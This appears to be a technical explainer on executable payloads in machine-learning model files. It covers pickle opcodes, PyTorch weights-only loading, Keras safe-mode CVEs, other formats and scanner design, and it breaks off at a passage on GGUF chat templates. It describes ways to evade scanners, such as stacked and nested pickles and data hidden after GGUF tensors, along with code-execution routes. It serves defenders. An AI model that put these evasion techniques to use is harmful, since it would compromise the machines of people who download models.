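# Executable payloads in machine-learning model files: format detection, capped fetching and the limits of static inspection

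## What a model file contains and what it means to inspect one

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set during training. A model file holds those numbers, along with whatever else another program needs to rebuild the model or run it. Developers share these files through public hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Most of what a model file contains is inert data, but some formats also let the file's maker include instructions that the recipient's computer carries out on opening it. A payload is code or instructions that an attacker has put in a model file and that take effect when somebody loads or uses it.

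### What saving a model stores

Most of a typical model file consists of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which are stored in large arrays called tensors. The weights are unusable without a description of the model's structure: how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how each feeds the next. A language model also needs a tokeniser, which is a vocabulary and a set of rules for splitting text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input. Developers also save settings such as hyperparameters (choices fixed before training) and training arguments, which *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) lists alongside the architecture and weights. All of this may go into one file or several. In a model built with the Keras library, for example, one file can describe the architecture while another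 holds the weights (Ali and Case, 2026, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*).

While a program runs, the model exists as objects in the computer's memory, with links between them that are meaningful only within that program. Serialisation converts these objects into a sequence of bytes that can be stored on disk or sent over a network, and deserialisation converts the bytes back into objects. The loader is the library function that opens a model file so that the model can be used. In PyTorch, the framework used for 93% of the models that Ali and Case scanned, the usual loader is torch.load.

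How dangerous a loader is depends on what the format allows the bytes to describe. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) divide formats into data-based and code-based. Safetensors, a data-based format, has a fixed layout in which a header gives the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor, and the numbers follow. The loader copies the numbers into arrays, and the layout has no place for a function. As Casey and colleagues point out, safetensors also cannot store the model's architecture, so that has to come from elsewhere, usually from library code the user has already installed.

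Pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format, is code-based because Python programs can define any kind of object, and no predefined layout could fit them all. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding objects, which can name functions for the loader to call and supply their arguments. If the file names a function that deletes files, a loader that doesn't restrict the instructions will call it. Developers have been slow to give pickle up because the feature that creates this risk also makes the format flexible. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (folders that each hold one model's files), all less than a year old and with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them, and the most popular of these files had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

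### Three moments at which harm can occur

A program that loads a model file first parses it, reading the bytes to work out where the header ends, how many tensors follow and how long each one is. A malformed file can exploit a bug in the program at this stage, even if the file contains no instructions. For example, it might declare a false length that the program accepts without checking. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, includes malformed structures of this kind among the things an untrusted model file may hold. Scanners also parse files, so a flaw in a scanner's parser puts the machine running the scan at risk.

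Loading turns the parsed content into a working model, and this is when a pickle file's instructions run. In March 2026, Ali and Case found an upload on Hugging Face that the uploader had presented as a Qwen2 language model. That model would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it, even without prompting the model, ran a command that connects to a remote machine and gives whoever controls that machine a command line on the victim's computer. The model had 108 downloads in three days.

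Other payloads act only when the model runs, that is, when someone gives it an input and it computes an output. A llamafile, which packs a model together with the program that runs it, can execute malicious code at this stage, and *4M Models Scanned* describes a detector that the security company Protect AI has built for this case. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case detected on Hugging Face, 22 acted during loading and 19 during execution, so a check that watched only the loading stage would have missed nearly half. Ali and Case loaded and ran each model in a separate process and recorded its requests to the operating system, so their figures exclude any payload that stayed inactive throughout.

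### Inspection as four steps

A scanner is a tool that examines a model file for dangerous content. It reads the same bytes as a loader, but a loader only has to get the model ready for use, so it may skip or tolerate anything that does not interfere with that. A scanner has to account for what the file contains, including parts that no loader needs. Most scanners use static inspection, which means they examine a file's bytes and structure without loading the model or running anything in it. Python's built-in pickletools module makes this easier for pickle files by listing their instructions one at a time without executing them. Hugging Face built its own pickle scan on this module, according to its *Pickle Scanning* page.

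Inspecting a model file means fetching its bytes, identifying the format, parsing the structure and judging the results. Suppose the file is a PyTorch model named pytorch_model.bin.

The scanner first fetches the whole file or selected spans of it from the hub. It passes the fetched bytes to the next step, and a careful scanner also passes on a record of the spans it did not fetch.

The next step is to identify the file's format, and the file's name is weak evidence of it. Ali and Case note that a .bin file may be a pickle inside a ZIP archive, a bare pickle, or an archive in TorchScript, a PyTorch format for models that can run without Python. Many formats have magic bytes, which are fixed values at a known position, usually the start, that serve as a signature. A ZIP archive, for example, normally starts with the letters PK. The software company JFrog's Xray scanner uses both header bytes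 and the extension, according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*. The identified format determines which parser runs.

ZIP is a container, a format that holds other files, so the parser then lists those files and sends each one back to the identification step. In a PyTorch archive, one of them is a pickle, and the parser reads its instructions in order. The parser outputs a list of the files it found, the functions named in the pickle, the arguments supplied to them, and any bytes it could not match to a known structure.

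Finally, the scanner compares this inventory with its rules and reports a verdict. The rules are often a denylist (listed items are forbidden and everything else is permitted) or an allowlist (listed items are permitted and everything else is forbidden). The verdict needs more options than "safe" and "unsafe". Lan and colleagues used six outcomes when they tested three scanners, including "clean", "detected", "not applicable" for a format the scanner does not cover, and "incomplete". If the scanner does not examine part of the file or cannot interpret it, the result is inconclusive and does not show that the file is clean.

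Each step works only on the previous step's output, so an error in one carries into the next. A scanner that misidentifies the file's format runs the wrong parser, produces an incomplete inventory, and finds nothing in it that breaks a rule.

### Why full downloads are costly

Fetching a model from a public hub can take more resources than any other step of inspecting it. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a report on fifteen notable Hugging Face releases from June and July 2026, covers models with between 0.56 billion and 952 billion parameters (roughly, weights). At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, the smallest takes up a little over one gigabyte and the largest about 1.9 terabytes.

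Hugging Face hosts more model data than most inspectors could download. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 26 November 2026 a security researcher using the name Root0ne scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. Of these, 226,310 held files in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers. Those repositories contained 2.56 petabytes of weights, an average of about 11 gigabytes per repository. Downloading these weights at a steady gigabit per second would take nearly eight months, and the GGUF repositories make up only 7% of all public model repositories on the site.

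Public model repositories would need repeated scanning, because new ones keep appearing and owners revise what they have already uploaded. According to theCUBE Research, the number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions from 1.41 million repositories, about three per repository.

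Researchers have handled the volume of data by sampling or by setting limits. Casey and colleagues analysed the 4,023 most downloaded of the 555,755 repositories on their March 2024 list, citing the computation and large downloads that the full set would have required. Ali and Case limited each file to 5 gigabytes. Because most of those gigabytes are weights and the executable part of a file can be tiny, a static scanner can instead request only the byte ranges it needs, or set a fetch cap, which is the largest number of bytes it will download or read from one file.

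### Flagged files and malicious files

Of the 9,544 pickle-based files that Qin and colleagues found in popular repositories, 8,859 had a valid Hugging Face scan result. The scan labelled 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". About a third of the files therefore carried some warning, but only about one in 420 carried the serious one. The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found no malicious behaviour in any of them. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, and used getattr, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Rebuilding a YOLO model requires getattr, but an attacker could also use it. The researchers did not manually check the 2,998 files marked "caution".

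Lan and colleagues separate two properties that a single label tends to conflate: whether a file contains something capable of executing code, and whether its maker built it to do harm. Some scanners deliberately report the first, so a flag on a harmless file is not necessarily a mistake. Protect AI, for example, treats arbitrary code execution as unsafe whatever the intent, reasoning that attackers can make a harmful payload look innocent.

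Popular repositories are also a safer sample than the hubs as a whole, because malicious uploads probably seldom last long enough to reach 1,000 downloads a month. Ali and Case instead ran several static scanners on 10,000 models drawn from new uploads of every kind. The scanners together flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed 8 of those as malicious. So malicious files do exist on the hubs, but only about one in seventy flagged models in this sample was confirmed malicious.

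### How Hugging Face scans uploads

According to its *Malware Scanning* page, Hugging Face scans every file in a repository at each commit. It runs two scans of its own. One uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. The other uses a tool named PickleScan and extracts each pickle file's list of imports, which are the functions and classes that the file's instructions refer to. The platform's older documentation describes ClamAV as unable to detect pickle exploits, but Cisco, whose Talos group develops ClamAV, has since extended it to cover threats specific to AI models.

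Outside companies add their own scan results. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, has covered the hub since October 2024, and VirusTotal (2025) announced a similar arrangement in October 2025. JFrog also scans model files. Its tool analyses any code it detects before labelling a file malicious because, according to the JFrog page of Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation, code inside model weights is not always malicious.

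Users see the scan results beside each file before they download anything. A badge marks the file as ok or infected, and the page lists a pickle's imports and highlights the suspicious ones. It also shows the outside scanners' findings, with a link to a full public report from VirusTotal. A single unsafe file puts a warning on the whole repository. JFrog cautions that some models marked as dangerous on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious ones are not marked. If a file has no badge, its scan is queued, in progress or has failed, and users cannot tell which from the missing badge. Hugging Face describes its import lists as a best-effort service that is "not 100% foolproof", and leaves it to users to check whether a file is safe.

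## How pickle files run code while they load

Pickle rebuilds most complex objects by importing functions and calling them, so the import lists that Hugging Face shows beside pickle files are not in themselves a sign of danger. To work out what a file will do, an inspector has to follow its instructions in order and see which values each one receives.

### A program for a small machine

Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for a "virtual pickle machine", the part of Python that carries out the instructions during loading. Each instruction is a one-byte opcode, sometimes followed by data such as a number or text. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 opcodes. Most only create plain values, combine them into lists and other collections, or move them around.

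The machine keeps its working values on a stack and in a memo. Most opcodes add values to the top of the stack or take them from it. The memo is a numbered store from which the machine can fetch an object again later, so that a list can contain the same object twice rather than two copies of it. The machine carries out each opcode once, in order, and has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. This hardly limits what a pickle can do, because some opcodes call ordinary Python functions, which can use all three.

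GLOBAL is followed by the name of a module, which is a unit of Python code, and the name of something inside that module, usually a function or a class. The machine imports the module if the program has not already done so, finds the named item and puts it on the stack. STACK_GLOBAL does the same, but takes the two names from the stack, where earlier opcodes have put them. Importing a module runs its top-level code, as Ohayon and colleagues point out, so a lookup can have effects even if nothing calls the function it fetches.

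REDUCE takes a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) off the top of the stack, calls the function beneath it with those values as arguments, and replaces the function on the stack with the result. Python's loader implements this operation in four lines of source code, none of which checks which function is being called.

BUILD sets the state of an existing object. If the object has a `__setstate__` method, BUILD calls it with the saved state. Otherwise, BUILD copies the saved values into the object's attributes. STOP ends the pickle by taking the top item off the stack and returning it to the program loading the file.

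A few other opcodes can lead to a call. INST, from the first version of the format, combines the lookup and the call in one step, and NEWOBJ creates an object from a class on the stack. Ohayon and colleagues name six opcodes that can lead to code execution, but they leave out STACK_GLOBAL and BUILD. Python's own disassembler, which colours opcodes by type, puts eleven in its group for lookups and calls, including those two. The longer list is the better guide for an inspector, since current versions of Python use STACK_GLOBAL by default when they save a function's name. The old opcodes matter too, because Python's developers never change or withdraw an opcode, so new loaders still accept all of them.

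### A pickle that calls print

The pickle below prints "hello" when it is loaded. It uses protocol 2, in which the GLOBAL opcode does the lookup.

| Opcode and its data | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top item last) |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 2 | Notes the version of the format | empty |
| GLOBAL builtins print | Fetches the function `print` from the module `builtins` | `print` |
| BINUNICODE "hello" | Adds a piece of text | `print`, "hello" |
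| TUPLE1 | Wraps the top item in a tuple | `print`, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Calls `print` with "hello", and the word appears on the screen | None |
| STOP | Removes the top item and returns it to the program | empty |

The function `print` returns None, Python's value for no result, so the program receives None instead of a model. The loader returns only when it reaches STOP, and by then "hello" is already on the screen. A program therefore cannot load the object first and then decide whether to trust it. If the file's last byte, STOP, were missing, loading would end in an error, but "hello" would still appear.

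A pickle can make such a call and still deliver a working model. Casey and colleagues added a call that lists the files in the current folder to the pickle of a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The call comes near the start, and the network's own opcodes follow unchanged. STOP returns only the top item on the stack, which is the network, so the user gets the expected model and may never notice the extra call.

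Neither pickle contains the code of the function it calls. According to the documentation of Python's *pickle* module, a pickle stores functions and classes by name only, and loading fails if the recipient's computer lacks the module that defines them. An attacker using plain pickle can therefore call only functions already installed on the victim's computer. This restriction is weak because every Python installation includes functions that run operating-system commands and functions that run text as Python code.

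Python's two commands for inspecting a pickle carry very different risks. `python -m pickle` displays the finished object, so it has to load the file and make every call in it. `python -m pickletools` only lists the opcodes, and Python's *pickletools* documentation recommends it for files from untrusted sources. The listing shows no names beside STACK_GLOBAL, and the text that opcode uses may have come from the memo, so a scanner has to track the stack and memo itself to know which function the opcode will fetch.

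### Why ordinary objects need the same calls

Pickle has dedicated opcodes for basic types such as numbers, text and lists. For an object of a programmer-defined class, it stores instructions for rebuilding it. When a program saves the object, Python calls the object's `__reduce__` method, which returns a function that will recreate the object and the arguments to pass to that function. The method can also return a state to restore afterwards. In the file, the function and arguments become a lookup and a REDUCE, and the state becomes a BUILD. Most classes inherit a default `__reduce__` method, so programmers rarely have to write one.

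The comments in Python's source code include the listing for an object that holds the number 42 and belongs to a small test class. In the oldest version of the format, GLOBAL fetches a function named `_reconstructor`, and REDUCE calls it to make an empty object of that class. The next opcodes create a dictionary that maps "value" to 42, and BUILD copies that entry into the object. Apart from BUILD, the machine performs the same operations as in the `print` example.

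Loading even a built-in type can require a function call. Older versions of the format have no opcode for raw bytes, so Python saves the bytes "abc" as instructions to fetch a text-encoding function and call it on the letters. Restoring an object may also legitimately affect things outside the program's memory. Python's documentation includes an example class that reads a text file line by line. When a program loads a saved object of this class, `__setstate__` reopens the file and reads forward to the line where the object had stopped.

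Up to Python 2.2, REDUCE called only functions that had been registered or marked as safe. The developers removed these checks in version 2.3, noting that nobody had done the security analysis needed to rely on them and that no use of pickle justified doing one. The documentation now tells users to load only pickles they trust.

### Where pickles sit in model files

Pickles remain common in new uploads. Ohayon and colleagues report that users added more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face over two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. Some of the pickle-based files are bare pickles, and others contain a pickle inside a larger structure.

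Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch's torch.save function has by default written an uncompressed ZIP archive, whose layout PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) describes:

- data.pkl is a pickle of the saved object, without the tensors' numbers.
- byteorder records the order in which the saving computer arranged the bytes of each number.
- data/ is a folder of numbered files that hold the tensors' numbers.
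- version holds a version number for the loader.

Each file in the data folder holds one storage, a block of memory that one or more tensors use. A storage can be much larger than a tensor that uses it. If a user saves the first five values of a 999-value tensor without copying them first, the file will contain all 999 values.

data.pkl holds an identifier in place of each storage. An opcode named BINPERSID passes the identifier to a function supplied by the loader, and PyTorch's function finds the matching file in the archive. Other opcodes in data.pkl call the PyTorch functions that assemble tensors from storages, so an ordinary PyTorch file contains function calls even if it stores only weights. For tensors on some accelerator chips, however, PyTorch pickles the numbers themselves into data.pkl, and the data folder may then be missing.

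Files from before version 1.6.0 have no container, and users can still produce this older layout by turning off the ZIP option. The first pickle in such a file holds only a large number that identifies the format. The file then contains short pickles with a version number and details of the computer that saved it, the pickle that describes the saved object, a pickled list of storages, and finally the raw numbers.

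Several other Python tools build on pickle. Joblib, often used for models made with the scikit-learn library, adapts the format for objects that contain large numerical arrays. It can also compress the result with gzip, zlib, bz2 or lzma, and a scanner has to decompress the file before it can read any opcodes. Dill extends pickle to more types of object, including lambdas, which are functions without a name. Plain pickle can store a function only by name, so dill has to put the function's own code in the file. A dill file can therefore contain functions that the recipient has not installed.

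NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, has its own file format, .npy. An array of numbers is stored in this format as a short header followed by the values. An array can also hold arbitrary Python objects, which NumPy saves as a pickle after the header. Casey and colleagues class the format as unsafe without separating the two cases, though only object arrays contain a pickle. Since version 1.16.3, NumPy's loader has refused object arrays unless the user sets the `allow_pickle` option.

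Machine-learning libraries add further routes. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues examined five of these libraries and found 22 ways of loading a model that end in unpickling. Some unpack an archive first, and others decompress or decode the data. A scanner needs to reproduce each of these steps to reach the same opcodes as the loader.

### Several pickles in one file

STOP ends a pickle, but the file may continue. Python's load function reads one pickle and ignores the bytes after it. A second call on the same open file reads the next pickle. PyTorch's loader does this with its older file layout, so those files normally contain stacked pickles (several placed end to end).

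*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) shows the first pickle in a demonstration file that has its payload in a later pickle. The first pickle consists of a version marker, the 24-digit number that identifies the older PyTorch layout, and STOP. A scanner that finishes at the first STOP would find one integer and nothing suspicious, while the loader would go on to the payload. Developers fixed this gap in PickleScan and other scanners after a researcher disclosed it.

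Reading each pickle separately may not be enough, because a pickle can refer to data stored by an earlier one in the same file. In an example from the comments in Python's source code, a program saves the same three-number list twice to one file. The first pickle contains the list and stores it as item 0 in the memo. The second is only five bytes long and fetches that item. An inspector who starts reading the second pickle with an empty memo cannot tell what it refers to.

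In a nested pickle, the bytes of one pickle are stored as a value inside another and do nothing until a function deserialises them. A listing of the outer pickle shows a long byte string and a call to that function, but none of the inner opcodes. To examine those, a scanner has to recognise the function as a deserialiser and parse its argument as a separate pickle. For this reason, the security company Trail of Bits says in its announcement *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that an import is safe only if it cannot trigger further deserialisation, even indirectly.

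Nesting also occurs in legitimate files. When a program pickles a PyTorch tensor with Python's pickle module, PyTorch writes the tensor's storage as a complete PyTorch file and places its bytes inside the outer pickle. The function `_load_from_bytes` opens the inner file during loading. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, stores some of the state it needs for 8-bit calculations as a pickle inside its checkpoints (saved copies of a model). According to NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*, the library reads this state with its own restricted unpickler and replaces `_load_from_bytes` with a version that applies PyTorch's safer loading mode to the inner file.

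### Weights-only loading

Python lets programmers restrict what a pickle can fetch. Every lookup goes through a function named `find_class`, which a program can replace with one that accepts only the names on an allowlist. The example in Python's documentation permits only five harmless built-in classes.

Choosing the names for the allowlist is difficult. Ohayon and colleagues give the example of getattr, the function behind many of the warnings on YOLO models. Hugging Face's Transformers library uses it in training_args.bin, a settings file that accompanies many models. Those files do not load if the allowlist omits getattr, but including it lets an attacker reach parts of objects that the list was meant to block. Trail of Bits excludes any import that can read or set an object's attributes.

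PyTorch's weights-only mode applies an allowlist to more than lookups. In this mode, torch.load runs the file through its own smaller interpreter instead of Python's pickle machine. Comments in PyTorch's source code describe the main restrictions. GLOBAL never imports anything and can only pick an entry from a fixed dictionary of PyTorch's tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors and a few standard collections. BUILD works only on tensors, model parameters and one type of dictionary, unless the user has approved other classes. The opcodes that append items work only on lists. The `print` example would fail at its second opcode because `print` is not in the dictionary, so REDUCE would never run.

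PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)* introduced the mode but left it off by default. Version 2.6, released in January 2025, turned it on by default. The new default does not apply if a program specifies a pickle module when it calls `torch.load`, or in builds that the version 2.6 source code identifies as internal to Meta, the company where PyTorch originated. It also does not affect programs that open a file with Python's pickle module or joblib instead of `torch.load`.

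Many users still have reasons to switch off weights-only loading. The PyTorch documentation advises developers to save only a state dict, a table of named tensors that the restricted interpreter can rebuild. Some older checkpoints contain the whole model as a Python object, including references to the classes that define its layers. PyTorch recommends loading these with the restriction off. Ohayon and colleagues, citing earlier research on a tool named PickleBall, report that weights-only loading refuses 15% of Hugging Face files.

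When a file fails to load, the user sees an error message with two suggestions. The user can repeat the call with `weights_only` set to False, which according to the message will probably work but can let the file run arbitrary code, or add the missing function or class to the allowlist. PyTorch advises users to do either only if they trust what they are allowing, but many people who download a model have little basis for that judgement. Using the allowlist can also take several attempts. PyTorch can list the names in a file that are not yet permitted, but it reads the opcodes without running them and so misses types that are created only during loading. These include some of NumPy's number types, so a user may approve every name on the list and still get an error.

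Administrators can set the loading mode for a whole program with an environment variable, a setting that the program reads when it runs. One variable forces weights-only loading everywhere, even where the code specifies the unrestricted mode. Another restores the old, unrestricted default wherever the code sets no mode. Both help people who cannot edit the code that calls torch.load, but the second can remove the protection from many calls at once.

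Protection against code execution comes from the interpreter that reads the file. Ohayon and colleagues describe saving only the weights as free of this danger, which is true when an honest developer has saved the file that way, but the recipient cannot rely on that. A state dict is stored in the same kind of archive as a whole model, and an attacker can put any opcodes in data.pkl, however the file is described.

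PyTorch's documentation says that the restricted interpreter does not prevent denial of service, in which a file crashes the program or exhausts the computer's resources. Memory corruption also remains possible, during loading or later. For example, a file might contain two permitted tensors, one of positions and one of values. If the user's program combines them into a larger tensor without checking the positions, it may read or write outside the memory set aside for that tensor. Researchers have also reported ways to run code despite the restriction, including a flaw in PyTorch versions before 2.6 (CVE-2025-32434) and an attack by Pradhan and colleagues that tampers with a library the allowlist trusts.

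## Where executable content can sit in other model formats

Most alternatives to pickle store a description of the model, such as JSON text or a graph of mathematical operations, and the loader builds the model from it. A description that can name any Python function is about as dangerous as a pickle. If it can name only arithmetic operations on tensors, the attacker has to exploit a bug in the loader or cause harm through the model's outputs.

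### Keras models and safe mode

Keras is a Python library for building neural networks out of layers. Its current format, .keras, is a ZIP archive whose core is config.json. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) explains that this file describes the model's architecture and settings. The weights are in a separate file in HDF5, a general-purpose container for large arrays. Older Keras models put the architecture, weights and training settings together in one HDF5 file, usually with the extension .h5. Keras 3 still loads these older files but shows a warning.

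For most layers, config.json needs only the layer's type and a few settings, because the code that does the computation is part of Keras. But a Lambda layer wraps a Python function that the model's developer wrote. Keras saves this function in the model file as bytecode, the compiled form that Python runs.

Loading such a model can be enough to run the function. When Keras rebuilds the model, it may call the layers to restore the connections between them, before the user has supplied any input. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) traces the history of this weakness, catalogued as CVE-2024-3660. To counter the weakness, Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode, a loader setting that is on by default and refuses Lambda bytecode.

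The configuration can also refer to a function by its module and name, much as a pickle does. Keras would import the module and fetch the function, which gave attackers another route to code execution besides bytecode. Digregorio and colleagues found that the loader accepted ordinary functions where it expected a layer, including one that starts other programs (CVE-2025-1550). JFrog reached a similar result with a Lambda layer that named an existing function instead of containing bytecode. Keras always passes a tensor as the function's first argument, which rules out many functions, but JFrog found one in Python's standard library that worked.

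Keras 3.9, released in March 2025, limited these imports to Keras and a few related packages. A model file could still import Keras's own functions, including one that downloads a file from a given address into a given folder. Digregorio and colleagues found another that turns off safe mode, which let their test model load a second model without restrictions. The download flaw is CVE-2025-8747, and the safe-mode flaw is CVE-2025-9906. Keras then required every imported object to be of a type it marks as saveable, and blocked several of its utility functions by name.

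Safe mode originally had no effect on .h5 files. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, explains that the loading function accepted the setting but never passed it to the code that reads this older format. A user could request safe mode, see no error, and still run a malicious Lambda layer. The researcher who reported the flaw asked several colleagues who specialize in security what they would expect, and none thought Keras would ignore the setting. Keras 3.11.3 applies safe mode to both formats.

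Vulnerabilities continued to appear in 2026, several of them in places that safe mode did not reach:

- **External TensorFlow models.** A layer type named TFSMLayer loads a model in TensorFlow's own format from a path in the configuration. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462*, Keras 3.13.0 loaded that second model even in safe mode, and the attacker's operations ran at inference (when the model processes an input). The Keras 3.13.2 release notes say that safe mode now refuses this layer.
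- **An unset safe mode.** Some functions rebuild a layer or copy a model without going through the main loader, which leaves safe mode neither on nor off. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) describes how the Lambda check treated this unset state as off. Versions 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 contain the fix.
- **Pickles inside a configuration.** TorchModuleWrapper lets a Keras model include a PyTorch component. OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) reports that a program rebuilding this layer directly, with safe mode unset, would pass the component's data to torch.load with weights-only loading turned off. The entry's version list gives 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as fixed, but its description calls 3.15.0 vulnerable.

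HDF5 creates a different problem because it lets one file refer to data stored in another. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) describes a weights file that makes Keras read any file the user has permission to read and place its bytes in the model's tensors. The attacker learns the contents only by seeing the model's outputs or a newly saved copy. Safe mode did not prevent this because it controls how Keras rebuilds objects, not how it reads weights.

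Keras blocked external links in versions 3.12.1 and 3.13.2. According to *CVE-2026-12480* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, 3.13.2 still accepted virtual datasets, which assemble an array from other HDF5 files. Keras 3.12.2, a later update to the older 3.12 release line, refuses both external links and virtual datasets and extends the checks to .h5 files.

Safe mode is therefore worth leaving on, but it has been weak protection against files from untrusted sources. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", but noted that the Keras developers might disagree. The underlying problem is that the loader uses the configuration, which is plain JSON data, to choose which Python objects to create.

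The same design led to security flaws in skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn models. A skops file describes a model in JSON, and the user approves any types that the library does not already trust. Digregorio and colleagues found two cases, both fixed in skops 0.12.0, in which the library checked one part of an entry but used another to decide what to run. A user could therefore approve a harmless name and have the library run a dangerous function.

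### TensorFlow SavedModel

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, has its own model format, a folder called a SavedModel. The file saved_model.pb in this folder holds a computation graph, which lists operations and the connections between them. Other files hold the weights and any extras, such as a vocabulary. TensorFlow's engine runs the operations, so the model can run without the Python code that created it.

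Most TensorFlow operations are arithmetic, but ReadFile and WriteFile let a graph read and write files on disk. JFrog demonstrates the risk with a model that adds 2 to its input and also writes text to the file that lists the keys allowed to log in to the user's account. An attacker who put their own key there could log in and run commands, even though the graph contains only standard operations.

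Sources disagree about when a SavedModel's operations run. JFrog lists loading as the trigger, whereas Palo Alto Networks says they run at inference. In JFrog's example, the write is part of the function that computes the model's output, which suggests that it runs at inference. A SavedModel can also specify an initialisation step that TensorFlow runs during loading, so an inspector should allow for both.

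JFrog's suggested check loads the suspect model with TensorFlow and then lists its file operations, so it is not static inspection and could trigger an operation set to run during loading. A scanner can avoid this by parsing saved_model.pb directly.

TensorFlow has no safe mode for SavedModel. Its security policy describes models as programs that TensorFlow executes, so users should run a model from an unknown source in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. TensorFlow Lite, a version for phones and other small devices, supports fewer operations, but Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, the documentation for an open-source scanner, warns that a TensorFlow Lite model can use the full set through an extension called the Flex delegate.

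### TorchScript and ONNX

A TorchScript file is a ZIP archive with pickled data and stored tensors, like an ordinary PyTorch file, but it also has a folder of code. The code is written in a restricted version of Python, which PyTorch compiles on loading and runs with its own interpreter.

TorchScript code cannot import arbitrary Python modules, but it can use PyTorch's built-in operators. One operator, `from_file`, connects a tensor to a file on disk and can write changes back to that file. Most TorchScript code runs at inference, but if a component defines a `__setstate__` method, PyTorch runs that method while loading the model.

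PyTorch's security policy advises users to treat TorchScript models like executable code from an unknown source. It also warns that PyTorch's tools for examining these models may run some of their code. In weights-only mode, torch.load refuses TorchScript archives, but a program can still open them with torch.jit.load, the usual loader for this format.

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a format for moving models between frameworks. Like a SavedModel, an ONNX file contains a graph, but its operators come from a limited standard list and are mostly mathematical. Digregorio and colleagues therefore consider arbitrary code execution unlikely, and the scikit-learn documentation describes ONNX as the most secure of its options for saving models. However, many scikit-learn models have no ONNX equivalent, and a converted model is mainly useful for inference.

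An ONNX model can use custom operators from outside the standard list. The file contains only the operator's name and settings, so the code has to come from a library that the user installs separately. An attacker would need to persuade the user to install a malicious library or find a dangerous operator in one the user already has.

An ONNX model can also keep its tensors in separate files, with the main file listing the path to each one. Large models need this because the main file cannot exceed 2 gigabytes. Promptfoo's scanner looks for paths that lead out of the model's folder, since a loader that followed one could read a private file as if it were weights. The ONNX specification forbids paths that step up to a parent folder, but the rule only helps if the loader enforces it.

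### How GGUF and safetensors files are laid out

GGUF, like safetensors, has no field for a Python object, and both formats are simple enough to describe byte by byte.

The designers of GGUF wanted a single file to hold everything needed to run a model. It was made for ggml, a library for running models on ordinary computers, whose specification for version 3 of the format sets out this order:

| Part of a GGUF file | Contents |
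|---|---|
| Fixed header (24 bytes) | The letters GGUF (4 bytes), the format version (4), the number of tensors (8) and the number of metadata entries (8) |
| Metadata | A name, a type code and a value for each entry |
| Tensor table | Each tensor's name, number of dimensions, size in each dimension, number type and starting position |
| Padding | Zero bytes up to the next multiple of the alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another value |
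| Tensor data | The weights, with each tensor starting at a multiple of the alignment |

Metadata values can be numbers, booleans, text or lists. Each piece of text starts with an 8-byte length, so entries vary in size and a parser has to go through all of them to find the tensor table. That table gives each tensor's starting position relative to the start of the tensor data, not the start of the file.

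The tensor table does not give each tensor's size in bytes, so a reader has to calculate it from the dimensions and the number type. For example, a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 values at two bytes each needs 33,554,432 bytes. A careful reader then checks that the file has that many bytes after the tensor's starting position.

A safetensors file has three parts. The first 8 bytes hold the header's length as an integer. The header follows as JSON and gives each tensor's data type, shape, and start and end positions. It may also contain a table of free-text notes. The rest of the file is tensor data.

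An example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation saves a 2-by-2 tensor called "embedding" and a 2-by-3 tensor called "attention". At four bytes per value, they need 16 and 24 bytes. If "attention" comes first, the header lists its start and end positions as 0 and 24, and those of "embedding" as 24 and 40. The file's size is 8 bytes, plus the length of the header, plus 40 bytes of tensor data.

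The tensors in a safetensors file must fill the data area exactly. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader rejects a file with even one byte left over. GGUF loaders ignore anything after the last tensor, and the attackers behind a campaign called Mir2k hid a Windows program there.

The safetensors check limits what an attacker can put in the file mostly to the notes, tensor names and weight values, all of which the loader treats as data. A safetensors model still needs other files, and any Python code among them is a separate risk.

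### Chat templates that run code

A GGUF file's metadata often includes a small program called a chat template. The template combines a chat's separate messages, which come from the user, the model and sometimes the application's operator, into the single sequence of text that a language model takes in. It marks who wrote each message in the style the model saw during training. The operator's messages, called system messages, contain standing instructions that models learn to give priority.

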